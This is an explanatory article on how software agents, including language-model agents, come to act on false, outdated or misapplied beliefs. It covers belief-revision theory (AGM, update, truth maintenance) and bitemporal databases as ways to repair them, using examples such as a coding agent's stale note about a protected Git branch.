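# False and outdated beliefs in acting agents: how they cause harm and how they are repaired

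## What an agent's beliefs are and how they go wrong

A software agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out. Many current agents consist of a large language model, which reads and produces text, connected to tools that let it edit files, send messages or spend money. Such an agent cannot check everything before every step, so it relies on information it acquired earlier, some of which will be wrong by the time it matters. A coding agent may follow a project rule that has since changed, and a shopping assistant may ship to an address that the customer has left. In both cases, the planning can be sound and the result still harmful because the plan starts from a false premise.

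### What counts as a belief

In agent design, "belief" is a technical term that does not imply consciousness. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents* (short for belief, desire and intention), explained why agents need beliefs using the example of an air traffic management system. The system must know the wind to estimate arrival times, but it receives only spot readings from some aircraft at some times. It therefore needs a component that stores information about the state of the environment and changes after each observation. Rao and Georgeff called this component the system's beliefs, which a programmer could implement as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. They distinguished beliefs from knowledge because beliefs need only describe the likely state of the environment. A design may assume that sensors are accurate or that the environment changes slowly, and in practice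 these assumptions sometimes fail.

The definition easily fits a database field. There is more disagreement about whether it fits a language model, which consists of billions of numerical weights. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed looking inside the model for a representation that separates true sentences from false ones and helps determine the output. They judge candidates by accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all matters of degree, and leave open whether any model has a representation that meets these criteria.

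*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested for beliefs through models' answers. Each model was asked 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If a model has something like a belief about a case, a single number between 0 and 1 should be enough to predict all its answers about that case. For the most capable models, it nearly was. Predictions of held-out answers ranked the cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for these models, while weaker models were much harder to predict.

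The test covers only yes-or-no unknowns, but it supports a working definition of a belief as a proposition that an agent has stored or encoded and can use when choosing an action. The definition includes use because information that an agent writes down and never reads again has no effect, as *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out. Beliefs are also supposed to be true, so *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats any untrue belief as defective.

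### A coding agent and a protected branch

A small example from software development shows most of the ways an agent's beliefs can go wrong. Git is a program that records versions of code, and GitHub is a service that hosts Git repositories. Each saved version is a commit, which points back to the commit before it. Git's handbook describes a branch as "a lightweight movable pointer" to one of these commits. In practice, a branch is a named line of work that moves forward as people add to it.

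Pushing sends commits from one's own machine to the shared repository. Git normally rejects a push if the shared branch has commits that the sender's version doesn't include. A force push skips this check and points the shared branch at the sender's version, which can remove other people's commits from the branch's history. This can be reasonable, for instance after tidying the history of a branch that nobody else uses, but on a branch that others rely on, it can remove commits they have based their work on. Owners can therefore protect a branch, and GitHub blocks force pushes to protected branches by default, according to its page *About protected branches*. Contributors can instead open a pull request, a proposal that others can review before the changes join the branch.

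Suppose that in March a coding agent finds that a project's release branch is unprotected and records this in its memory. In April the owners protect the branch. In May the agent has to deliver changes to the branch, but its copy of the history has diverged from the shared one. The agent reads its note and proposes a force push. If it had known the branch was now protected, it would have opened a pull request. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce a system that repairs such records before an agent acts.

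### Where an agent keeps its beliefs

A language-model agent has no single belief component like the one Rao and Georgeff described. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides a language model's memory into its parameters, its context window and external stores. For agents that work in teams or over long periods, it helps to treat inherited notes separately.

Training stores general facts, such as what a force push does, in the model's weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes such memory as often less transparent and harder to edit safely than memory outside the model. It can also fail without any sign. In *Route to Remember* (2026), models trained to carry a user's memory in their weights did well on recent material, but they forgot facts as these aged and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. An agent built this way might give a confident answer about a branch it had never looked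 up.

The context is the text the model is currently working from, including instructions, conversation and tool output. If the agent queried the branch's settings ten minutes ago, the answer is in the context, and it will usually be gone when the session ends. Beliefs can also shift within a session. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, split the run into separate continuations and questioned each one. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the models deliberated, so two running copies of one model may hold different beliefs.

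A memory store is a database or a set of files outside the model, and it holds the March note about the branch. The store persists between sessions, so the agent doesn't have to look everything up again, but this also means a fact recorded in March can still influence an action in May. A person or a program can read the store and correct an entry, which is far harder to do with the model's weights.

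Notes and summaries inherited from another agent state conclusions without the observations behind them. An agent that takes over the release work may receive the line "direct pushes are fine" with no date and no mention of which branch was checked. Ding and colleagues describe how summarising can remove provenance, the record of where a belief came from, and how a months-old summary can override newer evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher.

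Correcting a fact does not correct the conclusions others have already drawn from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions asked after a source fact was corrected. With an outdated conclusion still in memory, 90.7% of answers were right, compared with 99.6% when it was removed. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length resulted in 99.1% accuracy, so nearly all of the loss came from what the old conclusion asserted rather than from having an extra statement in memory.

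### False, outdated and misapplied beliefs

A false belief was already wrong when the agent formed it. For example, GitHub lets owners protect branches by name pattern, so one rule can cover every branch with "release" in its name. An agent that checks one of these branches by searching only for a rule with the branch's exact name will find none and record the branch as unprotected, even though the pattern rule already protected it.

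An outdated belief, such as the March note, was true when the agent acquired it but no longer is. Many papers call such beliefs "stale".

A misapplied belief is true of one place, project or person, but the agent applies it to another. For example, an agent may check the release branch in a test copy of a project, find that force pushes are allowed, and then rely on that result in the main repository. The agent's note of the result is accurate for the test copy but omits where it applies.

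Peng and colleagues cover these with one formal condition. In their scheme, a record has a value and data on its time, scope, source and authority. It is defective for a given task if its value differs from that of the currently valid record of the same fact, or if its scope or authority does not extend to the task. False and outdated beliefs both have the wrong value, and they are indistinguishable when the agent acts. The agent that searched carelessly and the agent with the old note propose the same force push. But an outdated belief needs an update because the world has changed, while a false one needs revision because it was never true. A false belief, unlike an outdated one, also gives a reason to distrust whatever else came from the same faulty search.

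All of this can happen without an attacker. A record can be authentic, unaltered and from a trusted source but no longer apply, so Peng and colleagues regard checks on a record's origin as insufficient. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives everyday examples of memories that are relevant to a task but unsafe to act on: a file path that now serves another purpose, a message whose recipient has changed, and a permission that has expired.

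### When a belief causes a failure

A bad outcome and a bad belief can occur together without one having caused the other. Peng and colleagues therefore compare two plans. Let r̂ be the record in the agent's memory and r* the currently valid record of the same fact. Let â be the action that the agent proposes with r̂ in front of it, and a* the action it would propose with r* instead, everything else being equal. The belief has caused a failure if three conditions hold together:

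1. The belief is defective: r̂ has the wrong value or does not apply to this task.
2. The agent would have acted differently on the correct belief: â ≠ a*.
3. The outcome of â is wrong or unsafe: J(â) = 0.

J is the product g × h₁ × h₂ × …, where g is 1 if the action achieves the task and 0 if not, and each h is 1 if the action respects a particular safety rule and 0 if not. An action that completes the task by breaking a safety rule therefore has a J of 0 and counts as a failure.

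The force push meets all three conditions, but how much damage the same belief does depends on the agent's permissions and the repository's settings. By default, GitHub's restrictions do not apply to people with administrator permissions. If the agent has ordinary write access, GitHub rejects the push and the task is left undone (g = 0). If the agent has an administrator's credentials and the owners have kept the default, the push goes through and may discard colleagues' commits, which breaks a safety rule.

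The same outdated note does no harm when the agent's task is to correct a spelling mistake in a project whose instructions require a pull request for every change. The agent opens a pull request whether its memory lists the branch as protected or unprotected, so â = a*. If the pull request introduces a bug, correcting the note would not have prevented it. A count of defective records in a memory store therefore overstates the harm they are doing at any one time, although a record that is harmless in one task may cause harm in a later one.

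A false belief can also change an agent's action without causing a failure. Suppose the agent's memory lists the branch as protected, but the owners have since lifted the protection. The agent opens a pull request when it could have pushed directly, and the changes arrive safely but later.

A belief is decision-critical if changing or removing it would change the action the agent proposes. A developer can test this by altering only that belief's record and running the planner again, several times if necessary, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Decision-critical beliefs may be true, and even a defective one may not have caused any harm. For example, suppose an agent has a note that a branch requires one reviewer's approval when it now requires two. The note is decision-critical because without it the agent might try to push directly to the branch. The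 error has done no damage, however, because the agent would open the same pull request if the number were correct.

### Four points of intervention

Harm from a belief can be limited when the agent stores the belief, when it reads it, just before it acts, and after it has acted. What can be done at each point depends on what is wrong with the belief.

When an agent stores what it has learned, it can leave out a conclusion that its evidence does not yet support, or record the date and repository along with the fact. *Belief Memory* (2026) proposes storing rival conclusions with probabilities instead of one fixed conclusion. For example, after a call to an online service fails, the agent keeps rate limiting as one possible explanation, tries again, and updates the probabilities based on what it observes. This helps against false beliefs because the explanation that turns out to be right is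 still in memory. It would not have helped with the March note, which was correct when the agent wrote it.

When the system reads its stored beliefs, it can filter them by scope and age or compare sources. The design in *Route to Remember* checks an answer from the model's weights against a text store before relying on it. A scope filter would block the note that came from the test copy if the note names its repository. An age filter can flag the March note as old but cannot show that it is wrong, because many old notes are still true. Ding and colleagues found that retrieval tests mostly score whether the right content comes back and neglect whether the agent may still use it for the current task.

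Just before acting, the agent can check its belief again, in this case by querying the branch's current settings. *SafeCommit* uses a stricter rule, which allows an action only if it is safe under every interpretation that remains plausible. If an old note points to a directory that may since have become shared, the agent must not delete the files in it, even if it has general permission to delete files.

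Git has long had a narrow check at this point, the "force-with-lease" option, which allows a force push only if the shared branch still points to the commit that the sender expects. The option guards against overwriting a colleague's new commits but does not test whether the branch is protected, so the agent could pass this check and still break the project's rule. According to the manual for Git's push command, if the sender does not name the expected commit, Git compares the shared branch with a local record of where that branch stood, and a background program that refreshes this record defeats the protection.

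GitHub's block on force pushes also takes effect at the last moment, but it only stops the action and does not correct the agent's belief. The agent's memory still lists the branch as unprotected, so the next task starts from the same error. Repair replaces the defective belief with a verified one in the place where the agent will read it for later actions.

Once an agent has acted on a faulty record, correcting that record is usually not enough. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes how one faulty record can support an incorrect claim, alter a plan and end up in new memories. Its proposed method follows the recorded links from the faulty record to everything that depends on it, removes what has lost its support, keeps the rest and reruns the steps that affect the answer. For the branch, recovery would mean correcting the note and any summary based on it, and restoring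 the lost commits from a colleague's copy if one exists.

*MemTX* (2026) combines these interventions. It validates beliefs before committing them to memory, holds back irreversible actions until the beliefs behind them are settled, and repairs derived records and side effects when a belief is withdrawn. Few works address this kind of repair. Of the 435 that Ding and colleagues coded, 27 offered any way to roll back a bad record's consequences, and some of those only restore an earlier value in memory. Even fewer can reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

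## The logic of changing a belief

Correcting the March note about the release branch is easy if nothing else depends on it, but usually something does. The agent may hold a rule about what unprotected branches accept, a plan based on the note, and a summary written for another agent, and some of these have to change too. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied which beliefs to give up and which to keep since the 1970s. Their theories set a standard for an ideal reasoner and do not describe how language models behave, but anyone who builds a repair mechanism faces the same choices.

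### Expansion, contraction and revision

The dominant theory of belief change, AGM, dates from 1985 and is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It grew partly out of work on legal codes, where repealing one law can require changes to others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows logically from it. Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of a set A, so K = Cn(K). There are three ways to change K:

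- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from what is left.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first withdraws the negation of p and then adds p, which gives the Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. AGM then lays down postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. The six basic ones are:

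| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only what follows from p and its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | The agent ends up with a contradiction only if p is one. |
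| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K * p = K * q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates deal with learning several things at once. Together they require that if q is compatible with K * p, revising by "p and q" has the same result as revising by p and then adding q.

### Choosing what to give up

The postulates don't determine which old beliefs the agent gives up. Let u be "the release branch is unprotected" and f be "the branch accepts a force push". The agent read u in its note and believes it. It also believes the rule u → f, so it believes f. It tries a force push, and GitHub rejects it. The agent must now accept ¬f, and it can't keep both u and the rule because together they imply f. Logically, it may drop either one or both.

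AGM handles this by considering the largest subsets of K that do not imply f. If u and f are the only two facts involved, there are two such subsets, one containing the note and the other containing the rule. A selection function picks the best one or ones, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. If the subset with the rule ranks higher, the agent drops the note. If the two rank equally, the agent keeps only their overlap and loses both the note and the rule.

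Gärdenfors proposed that the preference should come from epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature explains more than a single observation does, so the agent should usually give up the observation first. A belief can never be more entrenched than something it implies, since giving up the consequence means giving up the belief too. When an agent contracts by p (and p is not a logical truth), another belief q survives exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. In the branch example, "f or (u → f)" is logically equivalent to the rule, so the rule survives if it is more entrenched than f. The agent then combines the rule with the rejected push and concludes that the branch is protected.

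Revision can also be described in terms of possible worlds. A world is a complete description of how things might be, and K corresponds to the worlds in which everything the agent believes is true. To revise by p, the agent moves to the worlds closest to K in which p is true. In 1988 Adam Grove proved that this construction gives exactly the same revisions as entrenchment if closeness is measured by nested spheres around K.

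The AGM postulates guarantee less than "minimal change", the phrase often used to sum them up, suggests. They allow an agent to discard all its earlier beliefs whenever new information contradicts any of them. Such an agent would forget a customer's address when a push was rejected. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) explains that Rohit Parikh proposed an extra axiom in 1999 to exclude such cases. Under this axiom, if an agent's beliefs divide into parts that share no vocabulary, new information can change only the part it concerns.

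### A book and a magazine

AGM assumes that old and new information describe the same situation. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates suits every application. They reserved "revision" for new information about a static world and "update" for changing beliefs to match a world that has changed, for example after a robot has acted.

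The agent looks into a dim room and sees that exactly one of the two is on the table, but it cannot tell which. There are four possible worlds:

| World | Book on the table | Magazine on the table | Compatible with the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | no | yes |
| w₂ | no | yes | yes |
| w₃ | yes | yes | no |
| w₄ | no | no | no |

The agent then learns that the book is on the table, which is true in w₁ and w₃.

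Suppose first that someone with a better view is describing the scene the agent saw. The news is compatible with what the agent believes, so by the vacuity postulate it keeps the worlds that fit both, which leaves only w₁. The agent correctly infers that the magazine is not on the table, since exactly one of the two was there.

Suppose someone has put the book on the table since the agent looked. The agent has to work out what each world it considered possible would have become. If the world was w₁, the book was already on the table and nothing has changed. If it was w₂, the magazine was on the table and now the book is too, which gives w₃. Getting from w₂ to w₁ would also require moving the magazine, and nobody has reported that. The agent is left with w₁ and w₃, so it knows that the book is on the table but not whether the magazine is.

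In symbols, [K] is the set of worlds compatible with K, and min picks out the closest worlds in which p is true:

- Revision: [K * p] = min([p], ≤ₖ), where ≤ₖ measures closeness to K as a whole.
- Update: [K ◇ p] = the union, over every w in [K], of min([p], ≤_w), where ≤_w measures closeness to the single world w.

Aravanis works through a version in which a robot is told to make sure the book is on the floor. Revision then leads to the conclusion that the magazine is on the table, even though moving the book would not put the magazine there.

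The same mistake can cause harm. Suppose exactly one of two servers, A and B, is handling a shop's orders, and an agent must shut down the idle one. It receives the message "A is handling orders". If A was handling them all along, B is idle and the agent can shut it down. If an engineer has just started A, B may still be handling orders too, and shutting it down could cut customers off. An agent that revises in this second case concludes that B is idle, and shuts it down, without enough evidence.

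The opposite mistake, updating when the agent should have revised, leaves the agent unsure about B, so it will probably check B again or leave it running. When the news is compatible with what the agent already believes, update keeps all the worlds that revision keeps, and sometimes more, because it leaves every world that fits the news unchanged. An agent that revises by mistake can therefore become too confident, and one that updates by mistake too cautious. This pattern isn't guaranteed when the news contradicts the old beliefs.

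### Problems with update

Katsuno and Mendelzon also gave postulates for update. One requires the agent to update each possible world separately and combine the results, as in the book example. Under another, updating by p changes nothing if the agent already believes p. In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) object that this postulate rules out temporary states, which change without any further action. They also question the postulate that a consistent update must have a consistent result. If an animal is dead, an update to "the animal is alive" should perhaps fail.

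A more basic difficulty is that the postulates do not require w₃ to be closer to w₂ than w₁ is. The argument about the magazine assumed this because fewer things have to move. Aravanis proves that some operators satisfy all the postulates and still give the wrong answer about the magazine. Marianne Winslett's earlier method avoids the problem by comparing which facts differ between two worlds, and Aravanis gets the same result by adding a postulate that an update must leave unrelated facts alone. A designer who adopts Katsuno and Mendelzon's framework therefore still has to specify what an action can affect.

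Counting changes also gives wrong results when new information contains an "or". Suppose the table is empty and the agent hears that a robot has put the book or the magazine on it, possibly both. The closest worlds are those with exactly one of them on the table, because having both there requires a second change. The agent therefore concludes that only one is there, which the message does not support. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, argue that update should not treat "or" in this way. They examined ten update operations and found that most violated most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, but they considered all but one of the violated postulates undesirable.

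Alternatively, the agent can forget everything it believed about the facts mentioned in the message and then add the message. In the empty table example, this correctly leaves all three possibilities open. But according to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, this method discards too much.

### Knowing which operation applies

An agent is rarely told whether a message calls for revision or update. "The book is on the table" is the same sentence whether the book was already there or has just been put there. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II* (Friedman and Halpern, 1999) argues that the usual contrast between static and changing worlds is slightly misleading, because revision requires only that the propositions be static. "The block is on the table" can change from true to false, but "at time 0 the block is on the table" can't, so an agent can revise its belief about time 0 even if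 the block has since moved.

This suggests attaching a time to each belief, as Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed. Suppose exactly one of the book and the magazine is on the table at time t₁. Learning that the book was there at t₁ implies that the magazine was not. Learning that the book is there at a later time t₂ implies nothing about where the magazine was at t₁. The two operations become one, since in both cases the agent adds a dated sentence and draws the conclusions that follow. However, to use its belief about t₁ at t₂, the agent still needs an assumption about what persists between the two times.

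Sometimes one observation calls for both operations. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe an agent that goes to bed believing the lawn is dry and finds it wet in the morning. The agent first revises its belief about the lawn. It then looks for an event that would explain the change, settles on rain, and updates its other beliefs with the effects of rain, so it expects the road to be wet too. The rejected force push calls for the same kind of reasoning. If the best explanation is that the owners protected the branch in April, the agent might consider what else they changed that month.

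Bayesian filtering also predicts how the world has changed and then corrects that prediction with an observation, but it uses probabilities instead of all-or-nothing beliefs.

### Beliefs stored with their justifications

AGM specifies what a good result looks like but gives little guidance on how a program should find the beliefs that need to change. Jon Doyle had already built a practical method for this in 1979, called a truth maintenance system. The system stores each belief with its justifications, which are the other beliefs the agent derived it from. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. Observations and assumptions need no justification, but the agent can withdraw them.

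Take an agent that has searched a project's settings and stored a chain of four beliefs:

1. No protection rule covers the release branch. (The agent takes this from its search.)
2. The release branch is unprotected. (Justified by belief 1.)
3. The branch accepts force pushes. (Justified by belief 2.)
4. The release can go out tonight. (Justified by belief 3.)

The agent then discovers that its search missed rules defined by name pattern, and it withdraws belief 1. The system finds every justification that cites belief 1, which leads it to belief 2. Belief 2 has no other support, so it goes out. Belief 3 depends on belief 2, and belief 4 on belief 3, so they go out in turn. If belief 4 had a second justification, for instance that a reviewer is available tonight to approve a pull request, it would stay in, and the release could still go ahead by a different route.

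Withdrawing a belief does not mean accepting its opposite. With belief 2 out, the agent no longer believes that the branch is unprotected, but it has no grounds for believing that the branch is protected until it queries the settings again. The system also keeps a record of beliefs that are out. If the search turns out to have been sound, the agent can restore belief 1 and the conclusions based on it without deriving them again.

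The system can also trace justifications backward from a contradiction to the assumptions that produced it. It then has to drop one of those assumptions and, as in AGM, it needs a preference to choose which one.

Truth maintenance depends on complete justifications. An inherited summary that contains only "direct pushes are fine" has no link back to the search, so the system would leave it in place.

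Outdated beliefs add a further complication because they were once true. If the branch was unprotected in March, a record that the agent's March push was allowed is still correct. Withdrawing the March observation would also remove that record. The agent should withdraw only its conclusions about the present, which it can do only if its beliefs carry dates.

### Recovery and belief bases

The most disputed AGM postulate is Recovery, a condition on contraction. It requires that K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so an agent that gives up p and later accepts it again must regain all its old beliefs. This is reasonable for someone who briefly doubts whether there is a dollar in their pocket, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where it isn't. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend points out that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that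 Cleopatra had a child at all. Later, a reliable source confirms that she had a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel is still the only source for that.

This happens because the belief set is closed under logical consequence. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to "if she had a child, she had a son". That conditional does not imply that she had a child, so it survives the contraction. Once the reader accepts that she had a child, it follows that she had a son.

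A defender of AGM can reply that this does no harm in revision. If the reader had learned that Cleopatra was childless, every conditional beginning "if she had a child" would be trivially true in AGM's logic, so keeping such conditionals would not change the result. The objection applies to an agent that withdraws a belief without a replacement. This is common, because learning that a source is unreliable often gives no hint of what the truth is.

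Attempts to define contraction on belief sets without Recovery have run into other problems. Under one such operation, called severe withdrawal, any two beliefs that aren't logical truths are connected so that withdrawing at least one of them also removes the other. If someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, either giving up the first belief makes her lose the second, or giving up the second makes her lose the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a plausible contraction operation on belief sets that doesn't satisfy Recovery is still an open problem.

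Another response is to drop closure and work with a belief base, a set of sentences (in practice finite) that the agent believes independently of the others. A belief derived from the base is lost when the sentences supporting it are removed. If the reader's base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", withdrawing "she had a child" removes both, because each implies it, and later accepting that she had a child does not restore them.

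Belief bases also distinguish between agents who have the same beliefs under AGM. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first and from his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. AGM can reproduce this difference only by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions.

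Closure also makes contradictions hard to repair. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence. An agent in that state can't tell which beliefs it started with. A belief base can hold two conflicting notes until the agent works out which to remove, which is much closer to how a memory store behaves.

Isaac Levi defended closure by interpreting a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, even if it hasn't worked out all the consequences. That makes sense of closure as an ideal, but a program has to store something finite. The disadvantage of a belief base is that results depend on how the agent has divided up its information. For example, an agent that stores "the branch is protected" and "the branch needs two approvals" as separate notes can withdraw one and keep the other, but if it stores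 them as a single sentence, withdrawing that sentence loses both.

### Repeated revision

AGM's basic postulates cover one change at a time. They determine what the agent may believe after learning p, but not how entrenched its remaining beliefs should then be, and the agent needs that ranking for its next revision. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. In these, ⊢ means "implies" and ⊬ means "does not imply":

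- DP1: If q ⊢ p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Learning p first makes no difference if q already implies it.
- DP2: If q ⊢ ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. If q contradicts p, the agent ends up where it would have been if it had never learned p.
- DP3: If K * q ⊢ p, then (K * p) * q ⊢ p. If q would have led the agent to believe p anyway, it still believes p when it learns p first and then q.
- DP4: If K * q ⊬ ¬p, then (K * p) * q ⊬ ¬p. If q would not have led the agent to reject p, learning p beforehand does not change that.

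All four are based on the idea that learning p should make worlds where p is true more plausible relative to worlds where p is false, without reordering the worlds within either group.

DP2 can make an agent forget too much. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about servers A and B is told in one message that both are running, and in a second that A is down. The second message contradicts the first, so by DP2 the agent must believe exactly what it would have believed after the second message alone. It therefore loses its belief that B is running, even though nothing it has heard casts doubt on B. This might be reasonable if the error about A discredits the whole first message, but not if A crashed between the two messages. Researchers have made many competing proposals for how the ordering should shift, and they disagree widely about which are adequate.

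### When new information is wrong

The success postulate requires an agent to always accept new information. This is dangerous for software that reads web pages, emails and messages from other agents, any of which may be mistaken. Non-prioritised revision lets an agent reject new information that conflicts with its old beliefs.

Semi-revision adds the new sentence to the belief base and then restores consistency by removing whatever has the least support, which may be the new sentence itself. In credibility-limited revision, the agent first decides whether the sentence is credible and leaves its beliefs unchanged if it isn't. Selective revision lets the agent accept only part of a message. For example, an agent might believe a colleague's report that a deployment failed but not their guess about the cause.

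David Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts them. An agent could sensibly protect a rule such as "never delete customer data without approval", but protecting a belief about the world is riskier. If the March note were a core belief, the agent would reject a correct message that the branch is now protected, however much evidence supported it. Always accepting new information makes an agent vulnerable to false messages, while protecting old beliefs makes it more likely to act on outdated ones. Recording the date of each belief eases this conflict, because the agent can accept both "the branch was unprotected in March" and "the branch is protected in May" without contradiction.

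### Computational cost

Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Exact revision of a large belief store is therefore infeasible in the worst case, and approximations may violate the postulates that motivated the theory.

Designers can restrict what the agent can express. If every belief is a simple rule of the form "if these things are true, then that is true", a program can check for contradictions in time proportional to the size of the store. But Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note that standard update operations can produce results that no longer fit the restricted form, and forcing them to fit violates some of the postulates. Truth maintenance systems show the opposite trade-off, because engineers designed them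 to run on real machines but without a general theory of what counts as a rational change. Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into working agents, and that the older systems contain useful ideas for doing so.

AGM assumes that the agent already has an entrenchment ranking, which faster computers would not supply. According to Almeida and Casals, the theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. In the branch example, it was easy to rank a general rule about GitHub above a two-month-old note, but it is harder to rank a user's remark from last week against a configuration file of unknown age. A memory store may contain thousands of such pairs.

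## When a fact held and when the agent learned it

Dating a belief removes many apparent contradictions, but the date a fact became true can differ from the date the agent learned it. Suppose a doctor changes a patient's prescription on 10 April, and the agent that orders the patient's refills learns of the change on 15 April. If the agent's memory keeps only the 10 April date, nobody can later work out what the agent believed on 12 April. If it keeps only the 15 April date, the agent will wrongly conclude that the patient was still on the old drug on 12 April.

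Database researchers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) argued that earlier proposals for storing dates had confused their terms, and it distinguished three kinds of time. Valid time is when a fact is true in the world. Transaction time, or recording time, is when the database holds the fact. User-defined time covers dates that the database stores without interpreting, such as a date of birth.

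The 2011 standard for the database language SQL (SQL:2011) calls the first two "application time" and "system time". According to the slides for the PGCon talk *Temporal Databases* (2019), other authors prefer "actual" and "record" time, or "stated" and "logged" time.

### Two intervals for every fact

A bitemporal store gives every fact two intervals. The valid interval runs from when the fact became true to when it stopped being true. The recording interval runs from when the store recorded the fact to when it replaced or withdrew it. Both intervals include their start and exclude their end, so a prescription that ends on 10 April doesn't overlap with one that begins that day.

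With both intervals, anyone can ask what was true at time v, according to what the store had recorded by time s. This is an as-of query. For a property k, such as a patient's medication:

answer(k, v, s) = the values in all rows about k whose valid interval contains v and whose recording interval contains s

The time when a fact held and the time when the agent learned it can be far apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking what an agent believed on Tuesday about the world on Friday. The memory system in *ECHO* (2026) can answer a query if exactly one supported, active record qualifies. If the query finds nothing, the system treats the result as missing evidence, not as evidence that the fact was false.

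Users can edit valid times, because these are claims about the world and may be wrong. Recording times are the history of the store, so the PGCon slides treat them as immutable and have the database maintain them.

### A changed prescription and a corrected one

Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, uses the example of a patient, Alice, whose record lists penicillin from March. On 15 April a new entry gives amoxicillin. Until that day, the store holds one row:

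| Medication | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin | 1 March | open | 1 March | open |

The new entry could mean that Alice's doctor changed the prescription, or that she had been on amoxicillin all along and somebody had entered the wrong drug.

Suppose the doctor changed the prescription on 10 April. The store should then hold three rows:

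| Medication | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin | 1 March | open | 1 March | 15 April |
| penicillin | 1 March | 10 April | 15 April | open |
| amoxicillin | 10 April | open | 15 April | open |

Penicillin's valid interval ends on 10 April. The store must still keep the original row, whose valid interval had no end date, so that it can reproduce what the agent believed before 15 April. It therefore closes that row's recording interval and adds a copy with the shorter valid interval.

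Now suppose the March entry was wrong, and Alice has been taking amoxicillin since 1 March:

| Medication | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin | 1 March | open | 1 March | 15 April |
| amoxicillin | 1 March | open | 15 April | open |

The penicillin row's recording interval closes, and no copy with a shorter validity interval replaces it, because Alice never took penicillin. The amoxicillin row is valid from 1 March, even though the agent learned about the amoxicillin six weeks later.

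| What was Alice taking? | If the prescription changed | If the entry was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On 20 March, according to the record on 1 April | penicillin | penicillin |
| On 20 March, according to the record on 20 April | penicillin | amoxicillin |
| On 12 April, according to the record on 12 April | penicillin | penicillin |
| On 12 April, according to the record on 20 April | amoxicillin | amoxicillin |

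On 20 April, the agent should say that Alice takes amoxicillin, whether her prescription changed from penicillin after March or the earlier record of penicillin was a mistake. A store that keeps only current values is enough to answer that question, but not to determine which drug she took in March. If Alice mentions a side effect she had that month, the agent should name penicillin as the suspected drug if the prescription changed, and amoxicillin if the record was corrected. Belief-change theory treats the change as an update and the correction as a revision.

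*TGMS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a database for agents that has separate commands for changes in the world and errors in the record. "Retract" ends a fact's valid time, while "correct" ends the recording time of an erroneous version and stores its replacement. A correction can apply to part of a period. In Zhang's example, a value is 1 from time 0 to time 100, and a correction changes it to 2 between 40 and 60. The database closes the original row's recording interval and adds three rows, with the value 1 from 0 to 40, 2 from 40 to 60, and 1 from 60 to 100. A query about time 50 now returns 2, but the same query against the record as it stood before the correction still returns 1.

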